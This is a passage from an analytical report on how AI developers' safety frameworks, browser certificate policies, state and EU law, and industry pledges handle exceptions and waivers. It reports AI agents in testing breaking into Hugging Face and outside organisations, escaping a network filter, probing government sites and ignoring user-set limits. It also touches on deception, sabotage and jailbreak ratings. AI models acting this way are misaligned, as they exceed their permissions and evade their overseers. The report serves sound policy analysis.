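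Removing a large authority can harm its customers, which in this case included Chase Bank, according to The Stack. Google limited the damage by having Chrome continue to accept certificates whose timestamps showed that Entrust had issued them before a cut-off date, so website owners could wait until theirs expired to switch to another authority. Google first set the cut-off for the start of November, then moved it to 12 November to match a Chrome release. Apple's cut-off followed on 15 November and Mozilla's on 30 November, according to DigiCert, which was advertising to Entrust's customers.

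This made the sanction easier to use. If removal had broken thousands of websites overnight, browser makers would have hesitated to remove a large authority, and the authority could have counted on that. In the compliance condition, S is only as large as the penalty an authority expects a browser maker to impose.

Entrust's chief executive did not contest the facts. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) called the decision disappointing but wrote, "We understand what led us here."

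The removal's deterrent effect on other authorities is less clear. DigiCert first refused all delays, perhaps with Entrust in mind, but changed its position within a day. Two other authorities, Telia and Hongkong Post, promised to stop delaying revocation, according to the Sectigo participant in the DigiCert discussion. The browser makers also tolerated a pattern of failures for as long as six years, and they had few penalties stronger than a critical public discussion but milder than removal.

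### A waiver procedure proposed and dropped

Mozilla first tried to create a milder penalty. *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation* (Wilson, September 2024) suggested allowing delays under strict terms. A company officer would sign each request, and the authority would publish every request it granted and the number it had received. Afterwards, the website could obtain only short-lived certificates, lasting perhaps 90 days. Customers would then have had a reason to ask only when necessary.

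Most people who replied liked the idea. Aaron Gable raised a different problem. He said an earlier incident had affected 185 million certificates and a similar one would now affect more than 400 million. He worried that revoking so many at once would teach people to click past their browsers' security warnings.

Mozilla then ruled out exceptions to revocation deadlines. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 15 March 2025, and Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* explains that it "does not grant exceptions" to these deadlines. From September 2025, certificate authorities had to warn customers not to use public certificates on systems that could not tolerate fast replacement, require customers by contract to cooperate, and maintain plans for mass revocation. The auditor must list every late revocation as a finding, and repeated, poorly justified delays can lead to an authority's removal.

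The policy still sets out how an authority should report a deadline it intends to miss. The report must explain how revocation would seriously harm third parties and why the situation is "exceptionally rare and unavoidable". An authority can therefore still delay revocation, as DigiCert did, but it can no longer tell customers that Mozilla's rules permit the delay. Because every delay requires a public report, researchers could compare the number of delays before and after 2025 to see whether the stricter wording worked.

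An earlier draft of Mozilla's policy would have required certificate authorities to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates every year as a test. In *MRSP 3.0*, the discussion of the draft, one critic objected that customers' contracts did not allow for this and that such rules belonged in the CA/Browser Forum. The Chrome team also opposed these "fire drills", and Mozilla's current rules on delayed revocation do not include them. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) later considered a ballot to require authorities to write mass-revocation plans and test them annually, and Mozilla's policy now refers to the resulting section of the Baseline Requirements.

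Version 3.1 took effect on 1 July 2026 and focuses on audits. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) presents it as a way to make authorities' operations easier to understand and check. For audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, authorities must obtain a detailed report on what the auditor tested and found. Mozilla can require them to provide the report within 30 days, but it will not be made public.

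### Certificates that expire sooner

In 2025 the Forum also voted to shorten the maximum life of certificates in stages. According to Sectigo, the limit falls to a little over three months in March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. By then an authority will also have to check again that the customer controls the web address if its last check is more than ten days old. Twenty-five authorities and all four browser makers voted in favour, nobody voted against, and five members abstained, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*.

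Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce the harm from a missed revocation, because even a certificate that nobody revokes expires within 47 days. This matters because revocation does not always protect people, and Mozilla writes that it is still working to make revocation "a reliable security control". Frequent renewal also pushes website owners to automate, and DigiCert had named the lack of automation as the main reason customers could not meet its deadline. Unlike the 2019 revision of the offshore drilling rule, this change may reduce the need for exceptions by making customers better able to comply. However, a company that automates ordinary renewals may still be unable to replace all its certificates within 24 hours.

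### The power of the browser makers

Four companies can decide whether a certificate authority stays in business. Under its policy, Mozilla can remove a certificate "at its sole discretion", at any time and for any reason, and need not explain its decisions about whom to include. Authorities can vote in the Forum, but not on a browser maker's own policy. The critic who wanted the Forum to settle the revocation rules was objecting to this arrangement, because Mozilla would have needed the support of two-thirds of the authorities voting there.

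The browser makers answer that they are deciding whom their own users should trust, and that no authority has a right to be on the list. Google considers whether an authority's value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it. Mozilla changes its policy only after public consultation and promises to publicise any removal of an authority for violations. Each company decides separately, which may keep them from breaching antitrust rules against joint boycotts.

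This answer is fairly convincing in Entrust's case, since anyone could read the incident reports and three browser makers reached the same conclusion. It is less help to an authority that believes a browser maker has judged it wrongly. An authority can appeal a Mozilla decision, but the appeal goes to the Firefox Technical Leadership Module Committee, which is part of the same project and whose decision is final.

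## AI developers' own safety frameworks and their exceptions

A company that trains the most capable AI models usually publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which model abilities require which safeguards. The company writes the policy, tests its own models against it and decides whether they may go ahead. An AI developer that cannot meet one of its own requirements can change it, whereas payment processors had to ask browser makers for more time with old certificates, and railroads have to petition a federal agency for waivers. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, have both loosened parts of their frameworks. In 2026 both also interrupted training, and OpenAI shelved a new model, though it is often unclear how much the frameworks influenced these decisions.

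### From capability threshold to release

To write a safety framework, an AI developer starts with a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and asks what a model would have to be able to do to help cause it. That ability becomes a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. A model is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a broad instruction.

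Staff then test the model. The results are often inconclusive, so the developer has to decide how to treat a model that might have crossed a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model as the first to reach that level.

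When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and protection against theft of the model. OpenAI requires these safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for those rated Critical. Crossing the threshold placed conditions on Astra's release but did not prevent it. OpenAI began releasing the model two days after announcing its rating, and restricted its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group.

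At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. It is less certain how often this happens, because OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, sets out a more detailed process. Every three to six months, staff write a Risk Report on the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report is adequate and what may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members hold no shares and choose some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument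 that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Requiring their approval in this case is sensible, because any company in a race can make that argument.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of breaches. NASA's booster manager had a similar mix of duties when he waived his own launch constraint. Anthropic partly guards against this by letting staff report a breach to an executive outside the officer's chain of command. If the report concerns the officer, a board member must receive it.

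Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under its September 2025 framework, an internal governance body judges whether the argument for a model's safety is good enough to justify releasing the model.

Under Anthropic's framework, outsiders can comment but cannot block a release. If a model crosses the company's threshold for automated research and the public Risk Report omits important information, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version of the report. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

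### Judging whether a model has crossed

The threshold for automated research is probably the hardest to measure. A model that greatly speeds up AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

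Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as in two years at the normal rate. If progress normally multiplies by *g* in a year, the threshold is:

G = g²

In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for ninefold progress overall. The threshold would then be 81-fold progress. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to reach it, because twice the research may yield less than twice the progress.

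Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with an AI system. On the ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold progress, and a factor of two would mean 81-fold. That difference is too small to measure with confidence. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

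On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had said the day before that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The decision counts in the framework's favour, since Anthropic could have kept arguing that 1.97 fell short of two. Anthropic also made the decision even though it had rewritten the threshold in July to make clear that AI's contribution would not count if overall progress stayed level or slowed.

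Anthropic announced the decision in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so securities law may have prompted the disclosure as much as the framework did. Readers still could not check the decision, because Anthropic had redacted forecasts that METR saw. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but said that the details could help others speed up too, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

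### Flexibility without waivers

The companies get flexibility in these policies from how they word their commitments on rivals, substitute safeguards, breaches and amendments. They make little use of formal waivers.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less careful competitors | Promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adoption of its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
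| Substitute safeguards | May change its protections against chemical and biological misuse if the new ones are at least as robust | Leaders judge whether safeguards reduce the risk enough | A governance body judges the argument for safety |
| Breaches | Staff can report them anonymously; the board gets quarterly updates; public notice is optional | Staff can report them, and the company investigates | Aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |
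| Amendment | Chief executive and scaling officer propose; the board approves after consulting the trust | Leaders decide on the advisory group's recommendation | The company decides; it issued three versions in 16 months |

Anthropic's promises about competitors cover two situations and leave a wide gap between them. It will delay if it has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will do so soon. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' precautions when it has strong evidence that every competitor at its level can show the danger is contained. If, hypothetically, three developers were a few months apart and one was careless, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. It would be committed only to making a significant effort to match a rival's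 better safeguard that costs no more, and it says it will not necessarily delay to do so.

This gap is close to the current one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November 2026 that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. After readers found its policy unclear, Anthropic (2026) added a sentence in April saying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this freedom does not oblige it to.

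OpenAI says that before relaxing a requirement under its clause on rivals, it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, admit the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These terms are better than those the offshore drilling regulator set for many of its exceptions, which companies obtained without publicity. The clause still drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it, Fortune (2025) reported, and critics of the new version included Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

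The condition about overall risk may not restrain developers much. After one developer has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second can reasonably say that its own release adds little risk, and so can a third. NASA's managers similarly approved shuttle waivers one at a time, without anyone considering their combined effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed a form of alternative compliance. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the scaling officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. The looser 2026 policy requires Anthropic either to keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to record noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. Anthropic can therefore depart from the safeguards first and explain some months later, though it says it should try hard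 to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

### Revising the rule after missing it

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short of its policy in the policy's first year, and changed some of the rules it had not met.

Anthropic finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then changed the interval to six months, explaining that rushing to meet the deadline would have made the tests worse. Staff had also not designed the tests to establish the required safety buffer for a sixfold increase in the scale of training. Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a general duty to estimate how further training would affect the results, because the science was not good enough to support a precise number. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic kept the expectation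 that tests use these techniques and began tracking the gaps.

Each explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic volunteered the information, which is more than most companies in the earlier cases did. But the same company missed the requirement, judged that the lapse posed minimal risk, and rewrote the rule without needing a joint committee's vote.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard already excluded highly sophisticated employees working under the control of a foreign state from the attackers it had to protect against. On 14 May 2025, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right,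 but because Anthropic relaxed the rule just before it had to comply, outsiders cannot tell whether it was making a technical correction or had failed to meet the original standard.

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, while API took nine years to publish a second edition of its fatigue standard. Some of Anthropic's revisions were necessary because AI changes much faster than refinery work. Not every revision loosened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers. But three months later, it stopped giving fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead.

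### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The largest revision, version 3.0, came on 24 February 2026 and removed Anthropic's pledge not to train or release a model unless adequate safeguards were in place. The original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its precautions.

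Anthropic argued in its new policy that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It therefore separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

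One measure that became a recommendation was a security level, defined by the research organisation RAND, that is meant to withstand most attacks by the best state hackers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also added Risk Reports covering all its public models and a published list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap. The analysts' first reaction was nonetheless rather negative.

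Anthropic's argument has some force. A promise that the company would break under pressure gives false comfort, and a pause might have reduced total risk very little if its rivals had continued. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it could have made the pledge conditional from the start. The company also acknowledged in the new text that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others continued without strong safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge before keeping it required any sacrifice, so nobody will find out whether the company would have kept it.

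The goals in the roadmap are not commitments, and Anthropic can change them. It has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards, almost three months early. To meet the goal, the system had to find more of these flaws than the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for discovering them. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, unlike the chemical industry's goal of "ongoing reduction" in pollution, but Anthropic itself judged the result.

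### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

A developer can also avoid needing a waiver by interpreting its rule narrowly. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first it had released at that level. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law.

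The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, and the company was confident it had complied with the law. It also planned to clarify the text.

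*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary that predates the dispute, gives the Midas Project some support. It describes cybersecurity in the 2025 framework as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". However, its author was summarising the framework and had no reason at the time to examine whether autonomy was also a condition.

OpenAI's reading makes some technical sense, because a model that cannot act alone for long has less opportunity to cause trouble. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. If the condition applied, the company was exempting its model for lacking an ability it could not measure directly. OpenAI also wrote the sentence, interpreted it and offered to rewrite it, whereas the regulator made the final decision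 when nuclear plants disputed the meaning of the fire rule.

### Why training stopped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen passwords and a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of its models running with weaker restrictions on hacking. It promised to take its findings to its advisory group and board committee under its Preparedness Framework.

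On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. The new monitoring increased computing needs by about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the tighter safeguards to the attack and to separate early evidence that Astra might be Critical.

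The incident and the framework therefore both contributed to the two-week halt. A possible Critical rating obliged OpenAI to consider safeguards during development, and Astra had not been involved in the attack. But the 2025 commentary on the framework had noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models. Nobody could have predicted from the framework's text that a possible Critical rating would lead to a two-week halt, and OpenAI was deciding what its rule required while applying it. It also began rewriting the framework, as Axios reported the same day in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

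The September pause followed an incident more directly. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tool access. Press reports also linked the pause to earlier episodes, which OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which its agents had probed American government websites.

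The best evidence that internal standards can hold back a product is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns, and the company halted the release in late September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. No outside accident involving the model forced the decision, and a developer loses revenue and customers when it holds back a new flagship.

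Even so, the standard that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra included more than the April 2025 framework. OpenAI says that since the Hugging Face attack it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. It made these rules during the most damaging months in its history, while politicians and reporters were watching closely. The episode shows that OpenAI will hold a model to a demanding internal rule at such a time, but not that it would do so after two quiet years. The offshore drillers' record before Macondo gives some reason to doubt that it would.

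Anthropic's summer pause also followed an incident. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude, its AI model, had broken into three outside organisations during tests of its hacking ability. It discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. It suspended outside cyber testing and, for several weeks, paused reinforcement learning in the settings it considered riskiest. Fortune (2026) reported that it also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an organisation working on AI standards, welcomed the changes but told the magazine that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

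His objection fits the evidence. Anthropic stopped because something had gone wrong. Its policy that summer did not require a pause, and the company had removed the earlier pledge five months before.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protection against theft. The company denied that any incident had caused the delay. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (Mathur) reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

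This came 20 days after Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met, so the framework may have had some influence. For that threshold, the company plans ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and systematic alignment tests, which overlap with the work it wanted time for. But the policy required a delay only in the two competitive situations described above, and Amodei did not claim that either applied. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's measures as first steps towards following a law Amodei would like to see, which would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development.

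Anthropic also faced considerable outside pressure. METR had reported on 5 November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so continuing at full speed would have made the company look hypocritical.

A better test of whether a framework binds a company would be a case in which the framework clearly required a delay, nothing had gone wrong, and the company stood to lose by waiting. None of the 2026 pauses quite fits. GPT-5.3-Codex came closer, if the Midas Project read the framework correctly, but OpenAI released that model.

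### California, New York and the European Union

California has made developers' safety policies enforceable in court. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a company with over $500 million in annual revenue that trains the largest models must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

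In SB 53, the legislature left nearly all the content of the frameworks to the companies. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. This resembles incorporation by reference, except that a developer can change its legal duty by revising its framework, without any official's approval. SB 53 therefore makes it risky for a developer to violate its framework quietly, but the developer may still weaken the framework if it discloses the change.

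The penalty is also small compared with the money at stake. If a delay would cost a developer a hypothetical $50 million, complying would still cost more than a $1 million fine, even if the state detected every breach. Damage to the company's reputation may matter more, and a finding that it had lied about safety would be especially damaging after a stock-market listing.

Companies can further limit their exposure by keeping their legal duties in a separate document. Anthropic says it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks and keeps its scaling policy for the risks it considers most important. OpenAI covers its duties under EU law in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that approach goes beyond the law. There is a good argument for this separation, since lawyers would otherwise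 remove ambitious promises from a document that a court might enforce. But it also means that breaching the better-known policy does not automatically break the law.

New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

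European law gives regulators more power. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, published in July 2025, that outside experts drafted for the European Commission. Joining is voluntary, but a company that stays out must satisfy the Commission another way. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

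As an alternative form of compliance, the code lets a developer skip the independent outside testing it otherwise expects if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The new model must bring no materially different risks, score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, and have no known difference that would make it riskier. This avoids repeating expensive work for a minor update.

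This exception is narrower than the American one for "substantially equivalent" medical devices, because a more capable model should fail the comparison. But the comparison depends on tests that the developer normally runs itself, and if they miss a new ability, the model will look equivalent when it is not.

By the end of November 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appeared to have penalized a developer publicly for departing from its own framework. No court has ruled on OpenAI's reading of its own framework. Until one does, a developer cannot be sure whether a judge would accept its later explanation of an ambiguous clause or hold it to an ordinary reader's understanding.

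## Joint standards for frontier AI: the planned standards authority and the White House accord

An AI developer can change its own safety framework whenever its leaders agree to, but it would need its competitors' consent to change a standard it shared with them. Those competitors would also have their own reasons to object if it broke the rules. Developers have signed several joint pledges since 2023, but none had a body to enforce it. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body for the industry. The same month, they and three other companies signed a safety accord at the White House.

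### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

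The July text applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company whose models always trailed the best would never have had to do anything under it. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

The White House set up no system for monitoring the pledges. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess compliance from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own words, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had satisfied each one by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed compliance, so leaks and news reports did not count.

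OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, and earlier signatories generally did better.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on all three.

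Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences against spies secret. Some signatories also mostly used other companies' models and had few model weights of their own to protect. But the public could not tell whether a company was withholding information or neglecting its commitments, and the pledges did not appoint anyone else to check.

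The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, since companies might have done some of this work without them. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises to the outgoing administration. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some said they would, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The new administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the pledges.

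The next joint pledge, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. Sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks in time for a summit in Paris the following February, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. It was easy to check whether companies met the deadline. xAI, for example, had only a draft that February and finished its framework in August 2025.

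The promise to stop is harder to enforce because each company sets its own thresholds and can raise them. When Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in February 2026, no joint body was responsible for deciding whether the new policy was consistent with the commitments the company had signed in Seoul.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. These six companies had the highest scores in the study of the White House pledges, each at least 60 percent. Their scores don't show that membership made them more careful, because they are also among the largest developers and were all in the first group to sign the pledges.

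The Frontier Model Forum drafts technical guidance, much of it about terms and methods. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts the tests that developers run before releasing a model, and draws on published research and advice from safety experts across the Forum's membership. A shared vocabulary is useful because developers currently test different things under the same names, but a developer can adopt it without running any more tests.

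A more recent draft is a scale for rating jailbreaks, or ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale covers cyberattacks and gives each jailbreak zero to three points on four measures: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The first measure matters most and limits the overall rating. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

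The scale compares a jailbreak with the other tools available to attackers, so ratings can fall over time. A jailbreak that scores two today could score zero in 2028 without anyone fixing it, if free tools are just as useful to attackers by then. This makes sense for deciding which flaws to repair first. But if the scale were used as a safety requirement, each developer would have to do less as other companies' models became more dangerous.

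The American Petroleum Institute also drafts in committees and takes comments, but it puts its standards to a formal ballot and answers objections. The Forum appears to have no published procedure for fining, suspending or expelling a member that ignores its guidance. Its documents mostly help with measurement, so they contain little that a member could violate.

### The planned standards authority

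In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most capable models before their public release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the tests would need expensive computers and highly paid engineers, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He suggested either a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

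OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower AI development on 12 September.

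On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gave the body's provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Nearly everything known about the plan comes from that article's anonymous sources. A news aggregator reported in early October that the authority had formally launched, but none of the three companies appears to have confirmed this, so as of early December it was best to regard the authority as a plan.

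The companies had first wanted federal involvement. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, gives the fullest account of how that changed. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new oversight. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

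The authority would reportedly do four things:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific working standards;
- set qualifications for the people and firms that audit AI developers.

The third task could make the largest difference. Companies can interpret "robust" security however they want until somebody specifies, for example, how many employees may have access to the weights. But the authority would start from promises that the companies can still revise. If Anthropic weakened a commitment in its own policy, the authority would have to decide whether to keep the stricter version. The authority's founders have not explained who would make that decision.

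The fourth task could avoid a weakness of the offshore drilling rules, which let oil companies choose their own verifiers. An authority that certified AI auditors could withdraw the certificate of a careless one. It would need enough independence to do so even when the auditor was popular with the authority's members.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources. The group also had not decided who would belong to the authority. According to 李, it did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, in the first round of assessments. Their models might come under the standards later if they became capable enough, but without a law Meta could refuse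 to take part.

The group was considering several people for the senior posts, though some had not yet been formally approached. Candidates for chief executive or chair included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who had advised the Biden White House. One possible scientific adviser was Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. He knows the subject well, but he would be helping to set standards for OpenAI, a company he has close ties to.

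In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) points out that the authority's enforcement powers were also unknown. No one had described how a developer could request a waiver either, though such requests seem inevitable. A developer might say that a required test does not suit a new kind of model, or that it needs to release a security fix before the auditors have finished. If the authority has no procedure when the first request arrives, its three founders will have to create one while one of them is waiting for a decision.

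### How FINRA differs

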